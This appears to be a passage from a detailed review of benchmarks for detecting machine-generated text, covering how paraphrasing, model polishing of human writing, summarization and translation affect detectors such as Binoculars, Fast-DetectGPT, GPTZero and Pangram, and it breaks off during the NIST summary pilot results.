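Dugan and colleagues ran DIPPER over RAID's machine text with the word setting at 60 and no reordering. In the 2023 test, the same settings had cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 8.7%. On RAID, five of the 12 detectors caught more machine text after paraphrasing and seven caught less. The table shows eight of the 12, with thresholds that flagged 5% of unaltered human text.

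| Detector | Original text caught | Paraphrased text caught |
|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 85.0% | 96.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 (large) | 56.7% | 72.9% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| Winston | 71.0% | 52.6% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 47.2% |

The commercial products in this table are the versions available in January 2024. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa detector improved because DIPPER is based on T5, which dates from about the same time as RoBERTa and GPT-2 and was trained on similar data. T5's rewording may have made the passages more like the machine text used to train the detector.

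In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), a simpler paraphraser, also based on T5, lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC by only 0.015 to 0.027 on three sets of text.

DetectRL gave a less favorable result for zero-shot detectors. Wu and colleagues altered text by paraphrasing it with DIPPER, translating it into another language and back, and polishing it with a language model. These changes lowered the detectors' AUROC by 15.67% on average. Trained classifiers had F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.99 across all the alterations in the benchmark when their training data included the same kinds of alteration as the test. Their F1 fell to between 0.73 and 0.92 when they were trained on some kinds of alteration and tested on others.

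The competition on RAID supports the first of these findings. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, the two best teams caught 99.3% of unaltered machine text and 97.7% when the test included all 11 alterations, at an FPR of 5%. But the entrants could train on every alteration in the test. Their results show that one detector can learn many known kinds of rewriting, but give little evidence of how it would handle a paraphraser absent from its training data.

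### Altering the human passages too

Most of these tests compare paraphrased machine text with human text that nobody has altered. Shill and Nandi altered both. They took 1,440 human and 720 machine passages from RAID and the same numbers from DetectRL, and ran nine publicly available detectors:

- Binoculars.
- Fast-DetectGPT with three different scoring models.
- Mean log-probability and mean log-rank.
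- Lastde, which treats a passage's token probabilities as a time series.
- RADAR.
- A RoBERTa classifier trained on HC3.

Each threshold was the 99th percentile of scores for half of the unaltered human passages. On the other half, the detectors flagged an average of 1.1% of the RAID passages and 0.9% of the DetectRL passages, close to the target of 1%. The same thresholds applied to the altered text.

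Shill and Nandi calculated AUROC in two ways. The one-sided version compares altered machine text with original human text, as earlier studies did. The two-sided version compares altered machine text with human text altered in the same way. The table gives results for RAID passages paraphrased by DIPPER, with TPRs at a 1% FPR on original human text.

| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, one-sided | AUROC, two-sided | TPR, original | TPR, paraphrased | Paraphrased human text flagged |
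|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 0.81 | 74% | 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 0.73 | 69% | 59% | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 | 0.907 | 0.74 | 58% | 53% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.725 | 0.849 | 0.66 | 38% | 26% | 7% |
| RoBERTa (HC3) | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.65 | 23% | 19% | 7% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 0.73 | 41% | 18% | 1% |
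| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.79 | 24% | 21% | 3% |
| Mean log-rank | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.68 | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| Mean log-probability | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0.67 | 21% | 6% | 0% |

One-sided AUROC rose for the first five detectors, but all nine detected less machine text at the fixed threshold. For Binoculars, both changes were statistically significant, though the 95% confidence interval for the fall in TPR is about 1 to 13 percentage points.

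### How AUROC can rise while detection falls

Paraphrasing can raise a detector's AUROC while lowering its TPR if it raises the scores of the lowest-scoring machine passages but drops some of the highest-scoring ones below the threshold.

Suppose 100 human passages score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and the threshold is 100, so the detector flags one of them. Ten machine passages change as follows:

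| | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Machine passages scoring 110 | 7 | 6 |
| Other machine passages | 3 at 20.5 | 4 at 90.5 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 70% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 |

Before paraphrasing, the three low-scoring passages ranked above only 20 of the human ones. After paraphrasing, they rank above 90, which raises the AUROC a great deal, but the detector still doesn't flag them. It also misses one passage that it flagged before.

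RAID contains many machine-written passages with low detector scores that paraphrasing could raise. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on ChatGPT's text when the model always picked the most likely token, but only 0.430 on randomly sampled text from MPT, an older open model. DIPPER rewrites both in its own style, and Shill and Nandi found that this made the machine text's scores more uniform. The explanation also fits Dugan and colleagues' results for Binoculars, which barely changed at a 5% false positive rate. The threshold is lower at that rate, so more of the passages with raised scores can exceed it.

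### Why a gain needs a two-sided test

A detector can score well on a one-sided test, where only the machine text is paraphrased, by recognizing the paraphraser. Suppose a paraphraser inserted the word "moreover" into every passage, and a detector looked only for that word. If no original human passage contained it, the one-sided AUROC would be 1. If the human passages were paraphrased too, the AUROC would be 0.5, because every passage would contain the word.

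DIPPER's traces are less obvious, but they have a similar effect. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 when paraphrased machine text was compared with original human text, but fell to 0.81 when the human text was paraphrased too. All nine detectors had a lower two-sided AUROC than on the original passages, though the difference was not statistically significant for one of them.

The most extreme paraphrase result came from RADAR on DetectRL. After text was translated into another language and back, RADAR's one-sided AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956, but its two-sided AUROC was 0.554, only slightly better than guessing. It flagged 37% of the translated human passages. Someone who saw only the one-sided result would conclude that translation makes machine text easier to recognize.

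Shill and Nandi measured 162 combinations of detector and alteration across both benchmarks. One-sided AUROC rose in 39 of them, significantly in 31, but none showed a significant gain in the two-sided test. Altering characters rather than words caused some of the worst failures, including detectors flagging nearly all altered human text, but cleaning the text before scoring largely reversed these failures.

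The one-sided test is useful in practice if only people hiding machine text use a paraphraser. In that case, the fall in TPR matters more than the rise in AUROC. But people also use software to reword their own drafts, and a detector that flags the software's traces would flag those drafts too.

### What changed on DetectRL

The fall in TPR after DIPPER only partly repeated on DetectRL. One-sided AUROC rose for all nine detectors, while TPR rose for five, fell for three and stayed the same for one. Binoculars went from 73% to 78%. Two-sided AUROC still fell for every detector, so that fall is a more robust finding than the claim that paraphrasing lowers detection.

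Other kinds of paraphrase did hide machine text from Binoculars, whose TPR fell to 60% after a language model polished the passages and to 9% after they were translated into another language and back. Shill and Nandi's statement that paraphrasing "no longer evades most detectors" therefore applies only to text paraphrased once with DIPPER. Rewording designed to evade detectors can still defeat many of them, in some tests almost completely.

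The machine text in both benchmarks also comes from generators from 2023 or earlier, and the study included no commercial detectors. The study gives good evidence about how to design a paraphrase test, but much weaker evidence about how often a 2026 detector product would miss paraphrased text from a 2026 model.

### Short passages

Shill and Nandi also shortened about a fifth of their RAID sources, both human and machine passages, to 50, 100 and 200 words without paraphrasing them. They kept the thresholds from the full-length text.

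Fast-DetectGPT's TPR fell from 72% to 32% at 50 words, while it still flagged only about 1% of human passages. Its scores for machine text drop on shorter passages because the gap between a passage's log-probability and the expected value grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length. In the earlier example with 100 tokens, the gap was 25 and the standard deviation about 8.3, for a score of 3. A 25-token passage with the same pattern has a gap of 6.25 and a standard deviation of about 4.2, for a score of 1.5. Human passages score around 0 at either length, so the detector misses more machine text without flagging more human text.

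Binoculars stayed stable at every length. It divides one average by another, so its score doesn't shrink in this way.

On short text, RADAR's TPR rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human passages. It evidently gives short passages higher scores whoever wrote them, so a threshold set on full-length essays would be useless for forum comments or short exam answers.

### Paraphrasing a passage in order to check it

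If a paraphraser leaves its own traces, a detector might paraphrase every passage itself before scoring it, so that someone hiding machine text would no longer control the final wording. Shill and Nandi tried this on 100 human and 100 machine passages from RAID, making five paraphrases of each, and also on machine passages that had already been paraphrased.

Detection got worse, with Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC falling from 0.95 to 0.81 on the original machine text and from 0.96 to 0.77 on the paraphrased machine text. The average score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for original machine passages and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human passages, so the gap between them shrank from 4.80 to 1.18. Both averages moved towards "human", whereas DIPPER had pushed many human passages towards "machine" in the main experiment. A detector therefore can't correct for paraphrasing by assuming that it always shifts scores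 in the same direction.

*Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) describes a model trained to recover the original wording from a paraphrase. Shill and Nandi cite its 22% gain in AUROC and contrast it with their own failure using a second paraphrase. The two results are compatible because a second paraphrase removes more of the original wording, while inversion tries to restore it. The inversion study also used DIPPER, with RAID's settings, to paraphrase human abstracts and film reviews. Its RAID test set contains equal numbers of original human, paraphrased human and paraphrased machine passages, so researchers can check whether a detector has recognized the machine author or only the paraphraser.

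## Human text that a model has rewritten

When a language model rewords a text that a person wrote, the content comes from the person and the wording from the model. A benchmark that labels texts "human" or "machine" therefore needs a rule for which label to give the rewritten text before it can count a detector's flag as correct or incorrect.

### One essay under two rules

Suppose a student writes an essay with their own argument and sources, then asks a chatbot to improve the prose, and a detector flags the result. The flag is a true positive if the course forbids machine-worded text, but a false positive if the course allows help with language.

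The choice of rule also changes a detector's published error rates. Suppose a class submits 100 essays: 60 that students wrote unaided, 30 that students wrote and a model polished, and 10 that a model wrote from scratch. The detector flags none of the unaided essays, 15 of the polished ones and 9 of the machine-written ones.

| Measure | Polishing forbidden | Polishing allowed |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 24 of 40 (60%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
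| FPR | 0 of 60 (0%) | 15 of 90 (17%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 24 of 24 (100%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |

University rules on AI use differ. One rule quoted in *Wording Matters* (2026) treats work "generated or materially modified by AI" as work the student did not produce. But *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) found that, of 55 institutional policy documents, 24 permit AI use within limits, 14 leave the decision to staff or individual programs, and four prohibit it by default. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) reports that Australian policies often restrict machine rewriting but less often address help with planning. A student there could break a rule by having a model reword their own ideas, but might not break one by writing up an outline the model produced.

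More labels would remove some of the ambiguity. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues) uses four classes that separate a text's creator from its editor, because policies often treat human text polished by a model differently from machine text disguised as human.

### ARB: four versions of each text

Gaetano Perrone and Simon Pietro Romano built the *ARB* benchmark to test whether a detector that catches ordinary machine text also catches human text that a model has rewritten. They took 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words, 600 each from news articles, amateur stories and web pages. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters then each produced three counterparts to every text:

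- Direct machine text, which the model wrote from a topic, such as a one-line summary of the news article.
- Rewritten human text, for which the model received the full original.
- Rewritten machine text, for which the model received its own direct text.

Both rewriting prompts specified the same meaning and about the same length, but different words and sentence structures. The collection has 23,400 texts, including the originals.

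The table gives the share of each kind that three detectors caught at an FPR of 1% on the original human texts.

| Detector | Direct machine text | Rewritten machine text | Rewritten human text | AUROC, rewritten human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% | 0.87 |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% | 0.67 |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% | 0.60 |

Two older trained classifiers caught less than 3% of every kind, so their results say nothing about rewriting.

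Detection rates for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars fell by only 10 to 13 percentage points when a model rewrote its own text, but by 60 to 78 points when it rewrote human text. Fast-DetectGPT still scored most rewritten human text above the originals, as its AUROC shows, but usually not high enough to reach a strict threshold.

Like *MAGE*, *ARB* counts rewritten human text as machine text, so Binoculars' 15.1% is a very poor true positive rate. A school that allows polishing would count those flags as false positives and find 15.1% far too high, even though the threshold flags only 1% of unedited writing.

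### Does the amount of rewording explain the gap?

The models changed human sources more than machine ones, although the instructions were nearly the same. Perrone and Romano measured the change by the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn each source into its rewrite, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.60 for human sources and 0.35 for machine ones. Human sources also lost more of their vocabulary and a little more of their meaning. The gap in detection could therefore come from the origin of the content, the amount of rewording or both, and Perrone and Romano don't claim to have separated the two.

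It isn't clear whether the extra rewording widened or narrowed the gap, because rewording can make a text either more or less predictable. If it made the human texts more predictable, the gap would have been wider with equal rewording.

The origin of the content could plausibly affect detection even when a model chooses every word. A person's article fixes the names, the facts and their order, so a model rewriting it can't simply produce the most likely continuation. The detector scores the rewrite without access to the original, so the text looks surprising, as in the capybara example. When the same model rewrites machine text, the content it has to keep was already predictable.

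A fair control would have the model change the same share of words in human and machine source texts. That may be hard, because models tend to edit machine text less than human text. The tendency is strong enough that some detectors, such as RAIDAR, score a passage by how much a model changes it when rewriting it.

Two paraphrase collections come closer to varying one factor at a time. Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, started with about 16,000 short human texts, mostly single sentences, and paraphrases of them by people. They added machine text, machine paraphrases of the human text, and machine text that a model had paraphrased once or three times. RADAR, usually the best of their 11 detectors, had these AUROCs when it scored one sentence at a time:

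| Comparison | What differs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original human text and direct machine text | Content and wording | 0.79 |
| Human text paraphrased by people and by models | Who chose the words | 0.65 |
| Human text and machine text, both paraphrased by models | Where the content came from | 0.63 |

Each factor alone left a weak signal, and Fast-DetectGPT did no better than guessing on the last comparison. But longer texts might give stronger results, because a single sentence gives any detector little evidence. Zha and colleagues conclude that detectors fail on human text that a model has paraphrased, but none of their five tasks compares such text with unaltered human originals, as *ARB* does.

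The other collection, HLPC, also includes paraphrases written by people, which lets researchers check whether a detector reacts to paraphrasing in general or only to paraphrasing by a machine. In *Understanding the Effects of Human-written Paraphrases in LLM-generated Text Detection*, Lau and Zubiaga (2024) found that including human paraphrases raised the TPR at a 1% FPR but may have lowered AUROC.

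### Light polishing

*ARB*'s models rewrote whole texts, but many writers want smaller changes. Saha and Feizi (2025) tested these in *Almost AI, Almost Human*. They took 300 human texts, 50 from each of six kinds of writing, and had five models either polish them to one of four degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major", or change a set share of the words, from 1% to 75%. They then removed versions whose meaning differed too much from the original, which left 14,713 polished texts.

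Twelve detectors flagged many human-written texts that a model had only lightly polished. GLTR flagged 41% of texts after "extremely minor" polishing by GPT-4o. After the same degree of polishing by Llama 2 7B, ZeroGPT flagged 32%, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. Heavier polishing often made little difference to the share of texts flagged. A large RoBERTa detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing, so a flag from it gave almost no indication of how much the model had changed the text.

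Several details make these results less alarming, though they don't explain them away:

- Saha and Feizi chose each threshold for the highest accuracy on wholly human and wholly machine texts. That gave thresholds of 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero, far below the 0.5 that other studies use. Even so, Pangram flagged none of the 300 unpolished texts, so the polishing itself must have raised its scores.
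- The FPRs they report for unpolished text seem to be half the true values. Several don't correspond to a whole number of texts out of 300 but do out of 600, the human and machine texts combined. GLTR's 6.8%, for example, is probably 41 of 300, or 13.7%.
- The models followed the instructions loosely. GPT-4o's "extremely minor" edits changed about 15% of the text by edit distance, and its "75%" edits changed only 38%.

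Even very small edits can affect the output of a detector that measures predictability. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o capitalized "wednesday" and corrected "then" to "than". Language models assign low probability to such errors, so correcting a few of them can make a text noticeably more predictable while leaving the writer's sentences almost intact.

### The same flags, counted two ways

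*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts, then ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on the rewrites with a threshold of 0.5. It shows that the same set of flags can support opposite complaints about a detector. Under Reading A, each rewrite is machine text, so the detector's errors are the rewrites it misses. Under Reading B, the human author is the source and the model is a polishing tool, so the errors are the rewrites it flags.

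| Abstracts from | Detector | Reading A: machine text missed | Reading B: assisted writing flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Pangram | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| 2013–2015 | GPTZero | 62.4% | 37.6% |
| 2023–2025 | Pangram | 19.9% | 80.1% |
| 2023–2025 | GPTZero | 51.5% | 48.5% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so a detector that improves under one reading gets worse by the same amount under the other. Pangram is the better detector for a journal that bans machine rewriting, but it would wrongly flag more text at a journal that allows it. Both detectors had an FPR of zero on the unedited 2013–2015 originals, which neither column includes.

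The paper's headline conclusion is that honest editing carries more risk than deliberate evasion. It bases this on a comparison between the high flag rates for "light" edits and the results of a humanizer, a tool that rewrites machine text to avoid detection. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of the humanizer's rewrites. However, the paper's appendix warns that the two figures depend on opposite labels and don't belong in one table of errors. The practical worry remains that a student who polishes openly may well be flagged, while one who uses a humanizer probably won't be.

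The "light" editing prompt invited more than proofreading, since it asked Gemini to make each abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes. Pangram's 64% to 80% flag rate is therefore not a good estimate for a student who only has a model correct commas.

### A minimum share of machine tokens

A benchmark can avoid this confusion by stating its rule as a number. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, call that number τ (tau). They label a document machine text if the share of its tokens that came from a model is at least τ:

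share = machine tokens / all tokens

If a model contributed 160 of an essay's 400 tokens, the model's share is 40%. The essay counts as machine text if the threshold τ is 0.3 and as human text if τ is 0.5.

Applying the rule requires a record of whether a human or a model wrote each token. Dycke and colleagues therefore had 99 people write in an editor that logged every change, prompt and model response. Writers could ask a model to continue their text or revise a selected part, and could reject what it produced. The researchers removed texts with long passages pasted from elsewhere, which left 362, including 95 written without a model. Their dataset, AITDNA, averages 51% machine tokens and 23 switches per text between human and machine writing. Its main weakness is that people wrote in an artificial setting, without the back-and-forth of an ordinary chatbot.

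Older collections set τ implicitly. DetectRL's polished texts and Mixset, another collection of human text edited by models, are all labelled "machine", even though some contain no machine tokens, so their τ is effectively zero. Scores depend heavily on τ. When Dycke and colleagues varied it between 0.1 and 0.5, the F1 of a simple log-probability detector changed by at least 0.07 on every dataset they tested, and by up to 0.8 on one.

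With τ at 0.5 on AITDNA, GPTZero had an F1 of 0.91 and an FPR of 11.5%, and Pangram had an F1 of 0.93 and an FPR of 15.5%. Of the 148 texts that count as human, 53 contain some machine writing, so these FPRs aren't directly comparable to the near-zero rates on unaltered human writing. GPTZero wrongly flagged 17 of the 148 and Pangram 23, and all of those flags could have fallen on the 53. Dycke and colleagues also counted a verdict of "mixed" as a flag, though "mixed" was probably the right description for many of these texts.

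Five of the eight open detectors flagged every human text. Badly placed thresholds are the likely reason, since one of the five, log-probability, had an AUROC of 0.82 on the same texts.

A token count still doesn't show whose ideas a text contains. Dycke and colleagues tested detectors against a rule that allowed machine-written sentences only if the writer had asked for language polishing. Pangram's F1 for individual sentences was 0.85 when every mainly machine-written sentence counted as a violation, but 0.25 under the polishing rule. GPTZero's fell from 0.87 to 0.26. The writer's request isn't part of the sentence it produced, so a detector that reads only the text has little evidence of whether the sentence broke the rule.

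### Grading the extent of editing

One response to these problems is to have a detector estimate how much a model has changed a text, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) describe the technique that Pangram 3 uses for this in *EditLens*. They had models edit human texts using 303 different prompts and measured the distance in meaning between each original and its edit. They then trained a language model to predict that distance from the edited version alone, since a teacher rarely has the original.

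The distance is a reasonable but imperfect target. Three people who read a lot of machine text compared pairs of edited versions and chose the more heavily edited one in each pair. Excluding pairs they judged equal, their agreement with each other and with the distance measure was 0.67, where 1 is complete agreement.

On Saha and Feizi's polished texts, EditLens scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the amount of text changed. The version of Pangram sold at the time nearly always gave scores close to 0 or 1, whatever the degree of polishing. Thai and colleagues also had detectors sort texts into human, machine-edited and machine-generated:

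| Detector | Accuracy | F1 on machine-edited text |
|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 90% | 0.87 |
| GPTZero | 75% | 0.51 |
| Pangram, earlier version | 73% | 0.43 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 61% | 0.61 |
| Binoculars | 49% | 0.37 |

The comparison favors EditLens because it was trained on texts made in the same way as the test texts, and several of the researchers worked for Pangram. But EditLens's F1, averaged over the three classes, fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails and to 0.85 on text from a new model, though its training data included neither.

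Other checks suggest that the score rises with the machine's contribution rather than with editing in general. One machine edit raised the average score by 0.38 on human text but lowered it by only 0.05 on machine text. When human experts edited machine text, the score fell in 89% of cases. Among the preset commands in Grammarly, a writing assistant, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest, which is roughly the order that a teacher who allows proofreading but not rewriting would want.

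*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found "notably" 27 times as often in machine-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often.

A single grade can still hide differences that matter to a teacher. *MixDetect* (2026) multiplies the share of a text that a model edited by how heavily the model edited that part. An essay with light edits to 80% of its text, at an intensity of 0.25, gets 0.2, and so does an essay with 20% of its text completely rewritten. *MixDetect* therefore scores each word, which would let a reader tell the two essays apart. Its overall scores rank texts much as EditLens does, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.94.

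Grading the amount of editing also leaves the school to decide how much is too much. Because the grade measures wording, a person's essay that a model has thoroughly rewritten can score like one the model invented. *IdeaLens* instead tries to detect whether the ideas came from a model. It detected 91.1% of documents whose ideas and prose both came from a model, compared with 97.3% for Pangram 4 and 81.8% for a small open version of EditLens. Those documents are the easy case, because both the ideas and the prose point to a machine. The figure that matters for a student with a model-polished draft is how often such a detector attributes the student's own ideas to the model.

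## Summaries and other texts tied to a source

A model that summarizes or translates a document has to keep its meaning, as when polishing a student's draft. In *HC3 Plus*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2023) call these "semantic-invariant" tasks and argue that their output is harder to detect than a chatbot's ordinary answers. Length, content and wording could each explain the difference, but researchers have directly tested only the effect of length.

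Many summaries and most passages in translation tests are only a sentence or two long, so a detector has few tokens to score. Fast-DetectGPT missed far more machine text when Shill and Nandi cut passages to 50 words. Stowe and Patil found that error rates varied widely on short texts and that most detectors improved as texts got longer, although two versions of DeTeCtive did worse again above about 400 words.

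The source also determines the content. A detector that doesn't receive it can't distinguish an unlikely name or fact the writer chose from one that came from the source, much as in the capybara example. This could plausibly cause errors, but Su and colleagues didn't test it separately from length.

Finally, a person and a model who summarize the same article can both borrow its phrases, which makes their summaries more alike. Su and colleagues tested this idea only indirectly, and its importance probably depends on how much freedom the source leaves the writer. Someone translating a single sentence has far less choice of wording than someone summarizing a novel. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared models' summaries of novels with those on Wikipedia. A model's summary was only slightly closer in wording to the human summary of the same novel than human summaries of different novels were to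 each other.

### What MAGE took from summarization datasets

*MAGE* does not test detectors on summaries, although three of its sources are summarization datasets. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, but *MAGE* took only the articles. It took news articles from CNN/DailyMail and dialogues from DialogSum, and used the news articles' human-written highlights only as prompts for GPT-4.

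### How HC3 Plus was made

HC3 Plus is built from datasets in which people had already summarized or translated something. The English part has the CNN/DailyMail highlights, XSum's one-sentence summaries, and translations from German, French, Chinese and Romanian. The Chinese part has article titles, summaries of social media posts, and translations from English. Su and colleagues gave each source text to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, then labeled its output "machine" and the dataset's own summary or translation "human".

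For paraphrases, HC3 Plus uses questions from the original HC3 corpus as the human text and GPT-3.5's rewordings of them as the machine text. HC3 Plus adds about 214,000 texts to HC3.

They first ran two RoBERTa detectors, one for each language, that other researchers had trained on HC3's questions and answers. The table shows some of the results.

| Kind of text | Human text flagged | Machine text flagged | Accuracy |
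|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 answers, English | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 1% | 42% | 71% |
| Summaries of Chinese posts | 1% | 9% | 54% |
| Translations from German | 34% | 46% | 56% |
| Translations from French | 34% | 48% | 57% |
| Reworded questions, English | 2% | 70% | 84% |
| Reworded questions, Chinese | 15% | 35% | 60% |

The detectors labeled most summaries as human-written, so they missed machine-generated summaries but almost never flagged a person's. On translations, they performed close to chance.

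Su and colleagues treat the reworded questions as a control because GPT-3.5 received roughly the same input for answering a question as for rewording it. The detectors were 99% accurate on the answers and much less accurate on the rewordings, which Su and colleagues take as support for their hypothesis. But a reworded question is usually much shorter than an answer, and the detectors had trained only on answers. The drop could just as easily come from the length or the unfamiliar kind of text as from the need to keep the question's meaning.

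### Training solves the summaries but not the translations

The next experiment suggests that unfamiliarity matters a great deal. Su and colleagues trained a new RoBERTa on HC3 Plus, which includes summaries, translations and paraphrases. They also trained InstructDGGC, a detector built from a model already trained to follow written instructions. It receives a description of the task and one example of each class with every passage. The table gives accuracy on the English test texts.

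| Detector | Answers | Summaries | Paraphrases | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on HC3 | 99.4% | 58.5% | 83.0% | 57.8% |
| RoBERTa trained on HC3 Plus | 98.8% | 99.2% | 96.5% | 71.4% |
| InstructDGGC | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 75.6% |

With suitable training, detectors classified the short English summaries about as accurately as full answers. Training had the same uneven effect in Chinese, where accuracy rose from 54% to 94% on summaries but fell from 63% to 61% on translations.

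The 99% figure may be due in large part to house style. For one of the paper's sample articles, about a range of McDonald's clothes and homeware, the human summary consists of fragments, with a stray space before a full stop, while GPT-3.5 wrote a long, complete sentence. A detector can learn to recognize the highlights of two news organizations without learning much about how people in general write summaries. A student's summary of a journal article might look more like GPT-3.5's sentence than the Daily Mail's fragments.

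Translations offer fewer cues of this kind. For one French sentence, the human version begins "The Philippines are not taking part in the end of the world", and GPT-3.5's has "participating" instead of "taking part". The rest differs more, but the two versions still share most of their meaning and much of their wording. Su and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to this similarity. The results fit that explanation but don't rule out length as a cause, since a single sentence contains little evidence of who wrote it.

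### Results on HC3 Plus in 2026

Stowe and Patil ran their 15 ready-made detector variants on two samples of 10,000 English texts from HC3 Plus, one of answers and the other of summaries, translations and paraphrases together. Eight of the variants had their lowest AUROC of all seven test sets on the second sample. Four of those eight had their highest on the first:

| Detector | AUROC on answers | AUROC on summaries, translations and paraphrases |
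|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-J) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| BiScope (creative writing) | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Zippy (LZMA) | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Zippy (ensemble) | 0.92 | 0.52 |

These figures don't show how well the detectors work on summaries, because Stowe and Patil don't report results for translation, summarization and paraphrasing separately. In the full English test set, 53% of the texts are translations, 31% are summaries and 16% are paraphrases. If the sample has the same mix, only about a tenth of the human–machine pairs used to compute the AUROC compare one summary with another. Suppose a detector ranked every machine summary above every human summary, but scored all summaries above all other texts and guessed on the other texts. Its AUROC for the whole sample would be only about 0.55.

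Detectors trained on HC3 Plus did much better on the same part of the collection. In *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026), Mady, Reschke and Schuller trained several encoders on it and set one threshold for each, using validation texts of both kinds. Average recall for RoBERTa was 99.5% on the answers and 86.6% on the summaries, translations and paraphrases. For BERT, an older encoder, the figures were 98.3% and 86.0%. Adding 30 measures of style, such as readability and vocabulary, hardly narrowed the gap.

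Their best detector, which combined those measures with DeBERTa, had an AUROC of 0.957 on the harder part. It flagged 92% of the machine text there but also 18% of the human text, a false positive rate that would be unacceptable for checking student work.

Mady, Reschke and Schuller suggest that detectors rely on surface patterns that don't survive summarizing, paraphrasing or translation. The earlier breakdown by task points more narrowly to translation. The published accuracies imply that the RoBERTa Su and colleagues trained on HC3 Plus made about 6,100 errors on the harder English texts, about 5,800 of them on translations. Its overall accuracy on these texts was about 84%, close to the newer detectors' 86% to 87%. Translations therefore probably also caused most of the 12-to-13-point loss in 2026, although the newer paper gives no breakdown to confirm this.

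A detector trained on HC3 Plus can perform poorly on text from other sources. With its threshold unchanged, the DeBERTa detector wrongly flagged 44% of the human texts in a large outside collection as machine-generated, along with 24% of paragraphs from scientific papers published before 2022. It caught 99.6% of answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote to HC3 Plus questions, but 82.7% of a smaller set by the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro. All the machine text in the detector's training data came from one version of GPT-3.5.

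### What still distinguishes a model's summary

Recent studies of summary quality found differences between human and model summaries that a detector might use, though the studies did not test detection. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that models' summaries had a less varied vocabulary, simpler sentence structure and weaker organization than human ones. In *Attention Flows*, all but one of the models wrote syntactically simpler summaries of novels than people did, and most wrote shorter ones.

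When summaries are meant to be very short, the machine versions can instead be longer than the human ones. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared human and machine summaries of scientific papers, and every model except Gemma 3 greatly exceeded the intended length. A detector that learned from these papers to treat long summaries as machine text would make mistakes on summaries of the novels. Anyone can also remove the length difference by asking the model for a particular number of words and trimming the result.

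### NIST's pilot study

The largest test devoted to summaries is a pilot that NIST ran from April 2024 to January 2025, described by Iyer and colleagues. Generator teams received 45 topics, each with about 25 news articles, and had to produce a summary of at most 250 words that answered a stated need for information. They tried to make the summaries indistinguishable from human ones. Detector teams received only the summaries and gave each one a score between 0 and 1. Four people also summarized the articles for each topic.

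NIST added the generator teams' new summaries to the detectors' next test so that both sides could adapt. Six generator teams and 11 detector teams took part, and the detector teams made 348 valid submissions.

| Round | Topics | Human summaries | Machine summaries | Detector submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 64 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 430 | 137 |
| 3 | 45 | 180 | 1,503 | 161 |

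In round one, NIST produced all the machine summaries with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 could not process all the articles for some topics, so it summarized only six of the ten. Later test sets kept the earlier summaries and added the teams' summaries.

Three teams made 299 of the 348 submissions, and one company made 92 of the 161 in round three, so the submissions don't represent 348 independent detectors.

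### Good rankings with poor scores

Iyer and colleagues report round-one AUROCs from about 0.4 to 1.0, though their tables include one as low as 0.34. GPT-4's summaries were not significantly harder to detect than GPT-3.5's. The table shows three submissions that ranked GPT-4's summaries well above the human ones, along with the two parts of their Brier scores (lower is better).

| Submission | AUROC | Brier score, machine part | Brier score, human part |
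|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.051 |
| 25 | 0.987 | 0.158 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.968 | 0.019 | 0.234 |

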